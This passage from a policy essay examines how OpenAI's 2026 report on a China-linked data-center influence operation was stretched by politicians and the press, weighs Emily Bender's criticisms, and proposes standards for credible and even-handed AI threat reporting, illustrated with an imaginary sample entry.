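Some of the people spreading the theory had money at stake. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a huge data center in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. O'Leary claimed that China was sending millions to one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* checked the group's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

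OpenAI published five days after the Axios story. It had internal records, which the other accusers lacked, but those records were about fake accounts. They provided no evidence that China was paying local activists.

Some politicians blurred this distinction. On 21 July, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate advocacy groups and nonprofits with foreign links. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), cites OpenAI's report in its first footnote to support the claim that foreign-linked entities may be shaping the debate. The letter doesn't mention that OpenAI found no breakout. OpenAI also had not accused any American organisation.

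John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more careful. He said there were "legitimate questions about data centres" and promised to keep investigating Chinese influence, according to IANS's *China using ChatGPT to target US AI debate* (2026).

Senator Tom Cotton's letter requesting an investigation came out on the same day as OpenAI's report, but it relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and did not cite OpenAI (Cotton, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) then covered the letter and the report in one story, where OpenAI's findings could seem to confirm the senator's much broader accusations.

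Commentators went further than OpenAI had. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing", although OpenAI had linked only one of the two groups to likely government clients, and those were provincial. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, called OpenAI's report a "blockbuster" and wrote that it made Senator Bernie Sanders' efforts against data centers look "even more reprehensible". Sanders had sponsored a moratorium on data centers, but the report did not connect him to the fake accounts. Rosen also conceded that the Chinese campaign seemed to have had little effect.

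Headlines had similar problems. OpenAI's evidence did not justify the verb "fuel" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (Sharp, 2026) was nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had found. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* was more accurate, and its headline added that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

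Independent researchers found little support for the larger theory. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR in June, "We haven't found much." Graphika had tracked the online debate for a year and found that Americans were leading it, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. In a Gallup poll that spring, 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities, which a campaign with no visible audience can't explain.

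In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which around 200, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy. Axios nevertheless ran the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reported that the accounts had probably used ChatGPT to make their images.

X's announcement gives some support to what OpenAI reported, because DiResta thought some of the accounts looked like part of the same network. But in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she pointed out that both companies have "skin in the game", and X released much less detail. Linvill reconstructed some of the missing activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

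DiResta argued more generally that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. In 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. About 84% of their 705,864 tweets got no likes. Researchers could publish that figure because they had the data, but they had no such data for X's 200,000 accounts.

OpenAI knew it was publishing during a political fight over this subject, and it could have added a sentence saying that it had found no evidence of Chinese money going to local groups. However, it isn't responsible for every footnote in a congressional letter, and it had repeatedly said that the operation failed. NPR and WIRED both quoted its caveats against the theory of Chinese control.

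### Emily Bender's four objections

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had questioned OpenAI's motives a year earlier in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter. She criticised coverage of the June 2025 threat report after NPR ran a story with no sources outside OpenAI, and thought the reporting let the company present itself as the "good guy" against China.

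One criticism of OpenAI's reports on Chinese influence operations is that they help the company's lobbying. American AI companies often argue that regulation would help China win, and regular reports of Chinese operations make that argument more persuasive. The June 2025 report is fairly weak evidence for this criticism, since it also covered operations from Cambodia and the Philippines and others possibly linked to Russia and Iran. The June 2026 report fits the criticism much better, because it tied OpenAI's own industry to American leadership.

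A report can help a lobbyist and still be accurate, so this is a reason to discount the framing more than the findings. Bender's other claim, that the framing extends from China to "all Chinese people", is harder to accept because Chinese dissidents are among the main victims in these reports. The operators in June 2026 tried to harass the commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi as well as Li Ying.

Bender also argued that the reports shift blame from OpenAI to its users. The company built the tool and encouraged everyone to use it, and she wrote that it had refused to try watermarking the tool's text as machine-written. A watermark could help a platform find fake comments, although operators could rewrite the text or switch to a model without a watermark.

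OpenAI can partly answer the concern that its own interests shape its reports. In February 2026, it reported that some posts had received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had received almost none, so the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the AI text. The comparison supports this conclusion, even though the conclusion suits OpenAI. The company has also disclosed cases in which its models helped. In June 2026, one user asked for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, and ChatGPT gave 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data. OpenAI said that the answer did not explain how to collect the data.

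Bender's objection about neglected harms is partly wrong. She asked about people who use AI text for fraud, but the June 2025 report included a Cambodian job scam and deceptive employment schemes, and the February 2026 collection described a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The reports from June to October 2026, however, covered only foreign influence operations. Bender also mentioned chatbots worsening users' mental health, which doesn't belong in a report on malicious users. Her point is stronger as a criticism of the press, if journalists cover OpenAI's investigations more readily than harm caused by its products.

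The objection about surveillance is the hardest to answer. Bender argued that OpenAI was doing a government's job without a government's constraints, such as the need for a warrant, and that many users don't realise their chats leave a record. OpenAI's reports show how much it can see. In October 2025, the company said it looked for patterns of behaviour by threat actors rather than "isolated model interactions". That may limit how many people's chats investigators read, but OpenAI still has to process conversations to find the patterns.

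Some monitoring is justified, because a company can't stop fraud or harassment without looking at suspicious accounts. But users can't check how often OpenAI investigates innocent people or what it shares with the authorities. Publishing reports helps a little, because without them the monitoring would probably continue and the public would know less about it.

The best reply to Bender is that disclosure helps people outside the company, as it helped Meta and journalists in the Burke Institute case. The June 2026 case is a weaker example because X seems to have suspended many of the accounts attacking ChatGPT without OpenAI's help, and it announced its wider findings nearly three months after OpenAI's report. But the news coverage had improved since Bender's complaint. NPR's story on OpenAI's report quoted Linvill, who had no stake in the company.

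### Campaigns closer to home

People connected to OpenAI have also funded political campaigns in the United States. The best-known group they have funded is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It launched in August 2025 to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). By the end of March 2026, it had raised $75.5 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million, together about a third of the total, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

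The newsletter Obsolete, a harsh critic of OpenAI's politics, collected evidence of other links, including a WIRED report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, "helped set up" the super PAC. Lehane said he was no longer involved in its daily work or decisions. In June 2026, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity" and that the company did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations."

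These statements can all be true, since executives can start and fund a group that their company doesn't run. But the separation may mean little to the politicians involved. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices often say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

Leading the Future's ordinary spending is not an influence operation, because the super PAC reports its donors and campaigns under its own name. Like people close to OpenAI, Anthropic has funded a political group. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safety. That is a more direct corporate link than any documented between OpenAI and Leading the Future.

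Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit sister organisation, used less open methods. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message that China's progress in AI threatened Americans. Lorenz had received one of the offers. Whether such a video is deceptive depends on whether the influencer tells viewers who paid for it.

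Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the debate. One, "John Doomer", posed as a radical critic of AI and posted an image of an assault rifle. If Build American AI ran that account to discredit its critics, it ran a covert influence operation. But "connected" could also mean that Build American AI hired the person who ran the account or only promoted it.

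OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no funding or other support. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, then called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, and OpenAI again denied providing funding. The documented link is therefore through the Brockmans and Leading the Future. On 31 August, Build American AI announced a campaign in favour of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and said it had about $50 million available, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

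The closest match to the conduct in OpenAI's threat reports is a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes Johnston's investigation, which started after a reporter named "Michael Chen" emailed loaded questions to a critic of the industry. The critic could find no record of Chen at the publication. The site had published 94 articles since late December, and a detection tool classified 69% of them as entirely machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but the site's code was better evidence. It included a button for generating story drafts and records of an automated editor. The editor had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the site published them all.

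The site's link to OpenAI is indirect. People had shared its articles on X only four times, and about half of that activity came from Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, which the Brockmans fund. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the site. Its articles also favoured drug companies and Republican Senate candidates, which suggests the work of a public relations firm serving several clients.

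In a statement apparently about the same site, Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. If so, someone working for the super PAC used the site, whether or not its leaders knew. This part of the chain is stronger than the rest.

None of OpenAI's threat reports up to October 2026 covers any of these campaigns, and no other AI company appears to have reported on them. The super PAC's advertising and openly sponsored videos don't belong in a threat report, but the fake reporters could. OpenAI exposed "Bogus Bylines" for sending editors articles under invented names, and its August definition of influence operations would cover an American firm that did much the same thing. A tiny audience would not rule the case out, since OpenAI reported on "Tech and Tariffs", which had almost none.

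OpenAI may have had nothing to report, because it isn't publicly known which company's model wrote the articles. Or it may have banned the accounts without saying so. But OpenAI could check whether the site used its models, and it has a good reason to publish the answer, because its president helps fund the super PAC whose vendor apparently used the site.

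## Standards for credible and even-handed reporting

No rule requires OpenAI to find out whether its models wrote the articles on The Wire by Acutus, or to publish what it finds. The table lists eight standards that would make such gaps visible. A company could adopt most of them cheaply and without anyone's permission. Totals and outside review are the most valuable because they cover cases a company hasn't disclosed, but they are also the two that companies will find hardest to accept.

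| Standard | Failure it would catch | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published rule for what gets reported | Facebook's silence about the Chinar Corps network | Awkward cases become harder to skip | Operators could stay just below the line |
| Totals of all disrupted operations by origin, including unpublished ones | Banning everyone's networks but reporting only adversaries' | Deciding what counts as one operation | A small number could point to a single operator |
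| One attribution scale with defined words | "Likely" and "linked" with no fixed meaning | Slower drafting and duller headlines | False precision |
| An annex of accounts, domains and archived posts | Anthropic's espionage report, which had no indicators | Staff time for archiving and redaction | It may expose bystanders and teach operators |
| Disclosure of government requests and tips | The Pentagon's request to Facebook | Worse relations with officials | Secrecy law may forbid it |
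| Disclosure when the publisher is the target or beneficiary | OpenAI's silence about its own data centers | One sentence | Almost any AI story touches an AI company's interests |
| Outside review under confidentiality | Cases withheld for bad reasons | Paying reviewers and showing them private records | Reviewers may come to depend on the company |
| Dated corrections | The STOIC page that OpenAI never updated | Continuing work on old cases | New evidence is often inconclusive |

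### A rule for publishing

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, applies a published legal definition that names no country. A record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, sets out the definition's four tests. A foreign state or other foreign actor must take part in the operation, directly or indirectly. The operators must aim to spread material deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. The material must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading, and it must be likely to harm the nation's fundamental interests.

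In June 2026, VIGINUM published a report on an operation it called "Rokh Solis". Fake websites and accounts had smeared the left-wing party La France Insoumise and three of its candidates before the municipal elections that March. VIGINUM found signs that the operators were in Israel, which is not an adversary of France, and the party they targeted was in opposition. The report has one chapter for each of the four tests, so a reader who doubts the finding can say which test it fails.

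An AI company could copy the method but not the definition, which protects only one nation's interests. The definition also requires falsehood, which would exclude many operations whose main lie is about who is speaking. Nor does it cover open influence. VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said in an interview in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (Pédech, 2026) that the American MAGA movement is powerful enough to affect French opinion without fake accounts, so its campaigning is outside the agency's remit. That is consistent, but it favours anyone whose audience is large enough that they don't need to hide who they are.

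A suitable rule might require OpenAI to publish a report, within 90 days of the ban, on any covert operation that reached Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, interfered in an election, harassed identifiable people or used a new technique. "Data Center Bandwagon" would qualify because its operators tried to harass a Chinese dissident, regardless of their views on data centers. "Tech and Tariffs" would be a closer call. Some operators would try to avoid meeting the criteria, but they would have to remain small, stay out of elections and harass nobody. OpenAI would still ban them and include them in its totals.

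The French case also shows why the rule needs a deadline. VIGINUM published its full report on 11 June, 81 days after the elections ended on 22 March. In the meantime, a government election-protection network published regular bulletins. Reuters also reported that French authorities suspected an Israeli firm called BlackCore, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy interrupted the interior minister to ask where the report was. François Piquemal, one of the targeted candidates, alleged in May that officials had redacted and shelved it, according to Mediacités' *L'État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes* (2026). The minister answered that the government had been transparent.

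VIGINUM may have needed the time, since its report cites web pages it archived as late as 21 May. But without a deadline, deputies could not tell whether the investigation was slow or had been suppressed.

### Counting what stays unpublished

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it processes and how many requests it receives from law enforcement. None of these figures is a count of influence operations by origin. A more useful table would show how many operations the company disrupted and how many it reported publicly in each six-month period, broken down by apparent country of origin, with a separate row for operations of unknown origin.

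Readers could then estimate the share of cases published, the last term in the selection formula, which they can currently only guess. Suppose a company disrupted 40 operations from state A and published 20, and disrupted four from state B and published none. If each of B's cases also had a 50% chance of publication, the chance of publishing none of the four would be one in 16, low enough to justify asking why. If the company had found only one operation from B, the chance of publishing none would be one in two.

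Publishing small numbers would reveal little to an operator that recognises itself in the table, because the company has already banned its accounts. The risk is greater for local staff, or for victims who have spoken to investigators. To reduce that risk, a company could delay the figures by six months or group small countries into regions. An entry such as "Western Europe: 3" would still give readers far more information than they have now.

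Publishing totals doesn't correct for a company's choice of where to look. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes an annual report on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference. In the fourth edition, EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, leaving 65% unattributed. Those shares add up to 100%, so it attributed none to anyone else. The EEAS explains on its page *The threat landscape* that its work focuses in particular on those two countries.

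The EEAS calls its data on influence operations a selective sample and warns that it does not cover all regions or languages. But the same report describes the result as "the most comprehensive mapping" of such activity in 2025, and a hurried reader will remember that claim rather than the caveats. An AI company should publish roughly how its investigators divide their time between regions, alongside its totals, so that readers can tell a country with no operations from one that nobody examined.

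### Saying how sure the company is

The best starting point for a common scale is a framework from Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, written for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and its European counterpart on hybrid threats. They sort the material behind an attribution into four kinds:

- technical evidence, such as network addresses and domain ownership
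- behavioural evidence, such as when accounts post and whom they amplify
- contextual evidence, such as language, narratives and who benefits
- a legal and ethical assessment of whether to assign blame publicly

Each of the four kinds of evidence can come from open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence, which makes a grid of 12 cells. In their worked examples, Pamment and Smith mark cells high, medium or low to show confidence. Readers of such a grid would see at once when an accusation depended on private technical data and had little public support.

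The Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* presents an updated version of the framework from an EU-funded project. Palmertz describes the current model as built on triangulation, meaning that analysts compare several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one indicator. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues tested the framework on real cases with a Ukrainian government centre. All the cases were Russian, so the exercise could not show whether analysts would apply the same standards to an ally.

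The grid grades the evidence but doesn't define the terms used in the conclusion, such as "likely". A company could take those definitions from the American intelligence standard, ICD 203, and give separate judgements for the country, the operator and the sponsor. In June 2026, OpenAI used a single "likely" for three claims about the "Data Center Bandwagon" users: that they belonged to a social media team, that a private Chinese technology company employed them, and that this company worked for provincial governments. The investigators were probably not equally sure of all three.

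Even VIGINUM would benefit from a fixed scale. In a heading of its "Rokh Solis" report, it wrote that an Israeli company was "probably" behind the campaigns, but in the text below it wrote that it lacked enough confidence to determine the company's identity and exact role. Dhiver told Pédech that the operation "could" share characteristics with BlackCore's activity. Readers might take these statements to mean a likelihood of anywhere from 40% to 80%. VIGINUM was much clearer about the client, saying it had no evidence of who that was.

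The EEAS's concept of an "information manipulation set", the digital footprint of what seems to be a single actor, who may remain unknown, is worth borrowing. Investigators can follow such a footprint for years under a name like "Storm-1516" without naming a government before they have the evidence. It would be better to avoid the label "state-aligned", which the EEAS uses for channels that it could not attribute, including 86% of the 3,000 that recurred most in its data. "Unattributed" would be plainer, and it wouldn't suggest a link to a state when nobody has identified the account's owner.

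Percentages can suggest more precision than investigators have, which is a reason to publish ranges and to use the weaker of two words when both seem to fit equally well.

### Evidence that outlasts the operation

VIGINUM puts links to archived copies beside its claims, which lets readers check them. According to the "Rokh Solis" report, for example, 403 of one X account's 416 followers had joined X on the same day, and at least 21 fake Facebook accounts posted the same link under a candidate's post between 00:01 and 00:02 one morning. These details make it very hard to believe that the support was genuine, though they don't identify anybody.

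After news organisations named BlackCore in May, its website and LinkedIn page disappeared. Archived copies survive, including one of a page where the firm claimed to control 1,600 fake profiles on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. If VIGINUM had only described that page, readers would now be unable to check the description.

A common format makes an annex more useful. The EEAS encodes every incident in STIX, a standard language for sharing threat information, so another team's software can search for the same domains or accounts. Using STIX takes training and some tedious data entry, but if OpenAI and Meta both used it, an analyst could compare their cases without reading both sets of reports line by line.

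From 2018, Twitter went much further and let anyone download the posts and account details of networks it had removed and linked to states, with the names of smaller accounts disguised. Academics and journalists could run their own analysis and disagree with the company's. In 2022, Twitter moved to sharing new data with a vetted group of researchers, and that programme lapsed after Elon Musk bought the company. AI companies that create archives should deposit them with a university or library, so that a new owner can't close them.

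The law can also compel companies to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The article also provides for researchers' access to data that is already public on those services.

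This could help outsiders check what a platform did with an operation's posts. It is less suited to checking an AI company's prompts, because it applies only to services the European Commission has designated as very large, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. A study of fake emails sent to schools in Lima would be unlikely to qualify. Still, access to data affects what researchers find. In the EEAS data, 88% of the activity was on X, which the EEAS attributes partly to X's data being easier to obtain than other platforms' data.

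### Requests, tips and the publisher's stake

In every entry, companies should disclose whether a government supplied the lead and whether any government asked them to delay, change or drop the case. Public bodies need the same standard. Pamment and Smith recall press reports that the EEAS softened a paper on Covid-19 disinformation in April 2020 after diplomatic pressure from Beijing.

Secrecy law may prevent a company from describing a government's request to withhold a case. The company could instead state in each report that it has received no such request, and omit the statement if it receives one it cannot mention. Attentive readers would notice the omission. Some internet companies have done this for secret surveillance orders. The practice's legal status is uncertain, and it does not reveal which government made the request, but it is better than saying nothing.

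Tips from other companies also belong in the entry. The main proposal for sharing between AI developers comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They have signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that it was unclear how the agreement works in practice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has helped against an influence operation.

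Sharing leads could plausibly help. VIGINUM found images made with Google's Gemini on two of the "Rokh Solis" websites. Google might be able to identify the account that made them, which VIGINUM can't do from public sources, and share what it learned with companies whose models may have written the comments. But all four of those companies are American, and if one of them tends to overlook allied operations, sharing leads will not correct the same tendency in the others. The Forum would be a good place to agree on a common scale and format, but a poor choice of reviewer because its members fund it.

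Chinese companies don't fill the gap. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks. The group campaigns for American leadership in AI, and the result supports its position, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Without detailed Chinese reporting, the chatbot industry has no equivalent of Kaspersky and its report on "Slingshot".

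The disclosure about the publisher's interests can be short. For "Data Center Bandwagon", OpenAI could have written, "We are building data centers in the United States and benefit from public support for them." A company should include this disclosure when the operators attacked or promoted the company, its policy aims, its investors or a large customer, but it needn't do so in every case that involves AI.

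### Letting outsiders see the files

Platforms have long shown cases to outside researchers, but Pamment and Smith explain why this falls short of review. A platform tells a small, trusted group about a takedown in advance, and the group writes a report confirming it, usually with public examples the platform suggested and without the private data behind the decision. These researchers have good reasons not to contradict the company that gives them access. Of the 59 reports Pamment and Smith examined, only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's and ten added evidence to someone else's.

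Two proposals from 2017 tried to solve a similar problem for hacking. In *Stateless Attribution*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues proposed a global consortium independent of governments. According to the study's abstract, the consortium would investigate at a victim's request, publish its findings for public review and help to standardise methods, names and measures of confidence. It would have members "across geopolitical lines" to avoid findings "tainted by political influence", as quoted by the Internet Governance Project. The second proposal, from the University of Washington (2017), recommended equitable geographic representation and internal accountability for such a body.

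No such consortium appears to exist, and its model would need to be adapted for influence operations. A hacked company can hand over its own servers as evidence, but people deceived by a fake persona have nothing comparable to offer because the AI company holds the prompts. The reviewers would therefore need the AI company's cooperation, preferably under a multi-year contract that the company can't cancel after an unwelcome finding. They should come from several countries, including some that are not US allies, and be free to publish a dissent.

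Reviewers should also choose the cases themselves. Suppose a company disrupts 60 operations in a year, publishes 30, and withholds the other 30, six of them for bad reasons. Reviewers who drew 15 cases at random from all 60 would have an 84% chance of drawing at least one of the six. If they drew the 15 only from the unpublished cases, the chance would be 99%. Researchers now review published reports, so they would find none of the six.

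Even this would miss operations that the company never investigated, so reviewers should test detection too. Researchers at the NATO centre once bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300, reported them to the platforms and found 80% of the accounts still active a month later. With an AI company's consent, reviewers could use test accounts to request the same fake comments in Persian, Russian and Hebrew, without needing to post them, and compare how often the company's investigators noticed in each language.

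A defined scale would also make corrections more informative. Leaks and court cases sometimes settle an old attribution. If a company had called 20 of the settled attributions "likely", meaning 55% to 80%, between 11 and 16 should turn out to be right. A much lower number would mean that the company was overconfident. Few cases are ever settled, and those may not be typical, so it would take years to learn much from this comparison. Companies can meet a simpler duty immediately by dating every change, keeping the old version online and saying what new evidence prompted the revision.

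### An entry that readers could check

Imagine that an American AI company has caught an operation it calls "Night Ferry". The operators were in Norvia, an imaginary American ally, and wrote about a port project in Teland, an equally imaginary country with an election coming. In the usual style, the entry might read:

> We banned a network of accounts linked to Norvia. The operators were likely part of a marketing firm with government clients. They posted comments about a port project in Teland and attracted little engagement.

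Readers would probably blame Norvia's government. They couldn't tell how sure the company was, or why it had chosen this case. A redrafted entry would separate the claims:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | "Night Ferry": a marketing firm in Norvia, client unknown |
| Reason for publication | Election interference. Of the 140 posts we found, 31 attacked candidates in Teland's election of 10 May. We banned the accounts on 3 March and published on 28 April. |
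| Country | Norvia, almost certain (95–99%). Strong evidence: payment cards, logins and days off on national holidays. |
| Operator | Bluewake Media, very likely (80–95%) if the country is right. Medium evidence: two users registered with the firm's email addresses. The firm denies involvement. |
| Sponsor | Unknown. A draft invoice mentions "the ministry" but names no country. We found no contract or payment. |
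| Reach | Category 2. The posts appeared on X and Facebook, with a median of 40 views. |
| Public evidence | 22 accounts, two websites and archived copies of all 140 posts |
| Withheld evidence | Prompts, login records and the names of junior staff. Outside reviewers have seen them. |
| Government contact | The first lead came from Meta. Norvia's embassy asked us to wait until after the election, and we declined. |
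| Our interests | Norvia's government is a customer. We have no stake in the port. |
| Revisions | 9 June: we raised Bluewake from "likely" to "very likely" after Meta matched a payment. |

A reader can open the archive, count the 31 posts and decide whether they attacked candidates. The probability that Bluewake ran the accounts from Norvia is between 76% (0.95 × 0.80) and 94% (0.99 × 0.95). The title refers to a marketing firm in Norvia with an unknown client, so it doesn't suggest that Norvia's government was responsible. An editor who disliked Norvia might have turned "the ministry" in the invoice into "government-linked".

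To keep a country's name from biasing an operation's label, the company could hide the name from a second editor and ask them to choose a label too. If the two labels differ, the first editor has to explain what background knowledge justified their choice. That knowledge may be sound, but the entry should mention it.

Outsiders cannot inspect the private evidence, such as the payment cards, so they have to trust that the reviewers who saw it judged the entry correctly.

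### Privacy, libel, safety and adaptation

A carelessly prepared annex could expose real people who replied to a fake account, or list a genuine user by mistake. Companies can leave out the replies, disguise the identities of small accounts, as Twitter did, and give vetted researchers the full version. Companies sometimes cite the EU's data protection law as a reason to share nothing, but Pamment and Smith point out that the law has significant exemptions for research and that platforms seem to exaggerate its restrictions when it suits them.

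AI companies should not use transparency as a reason to collect more data. Palmertz reports a concern that investigators who lack data may be tempted to exceed proper limits. Viginum's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* explains that one French decree limits the agency to publicly accessible content and another authorises its automated processing of personal data. An AI company's investigators read private conversations, so they need tighter controls, including a log of every account they open, which the reviewers could inspect.

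Libel is a serious risk when a report names a firm or a person. The risk may also distort labels, because a marketing firm is more likely to sue than a government. A nervous lawyer will therefore prefer "linked to Norvia" to "Bluewake Media", even when the evidence about the firm is better. The report should publish the facts ("two users registered with the firm's email addresses") instead of the conclusion, and include the firm's response after asking for one. Naming individuals requires more caution. VIGINUM named a man because a Facebook profile "could" match a name in the metadata of BlackCore's logo. A company shouldn't publish a private person's name on evidence like that.

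A company can justifiably stay silent for a while to protect its staff, as Facebook did for its employees in India. But an open-ended exception rewards governments that threaten people. The exception should lapse after 90 days unless a senior executive renews it in writing, and the reviewers should see each renewal. While it lasts, the company can still count the case in its regional totals. If the danger persists, the company could give the operation's public traces to researchers abroad and let them publish under their own names. But if a hostile government might still guess the source and punish local staff, the company should withhold the case.

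Operators will certainly read the annex. Pamment and Smith accept that companies are unlikely to ever release their most sensitive technical data. They ask instead for clearer methods and a broad account of how each source contributed to the company's confidence. "Night Ferry" follows that advice. Bluewake learns that payment cards and email addresses exposed it, which it might have guessed, but it doesn't learn which card or how investigators linked that card to the accounts. It may hide its identity better next time. If the company still relied on an unusual clue to track other operations, it could write "technical evidence, seen by reviewers" and leave the clue out.
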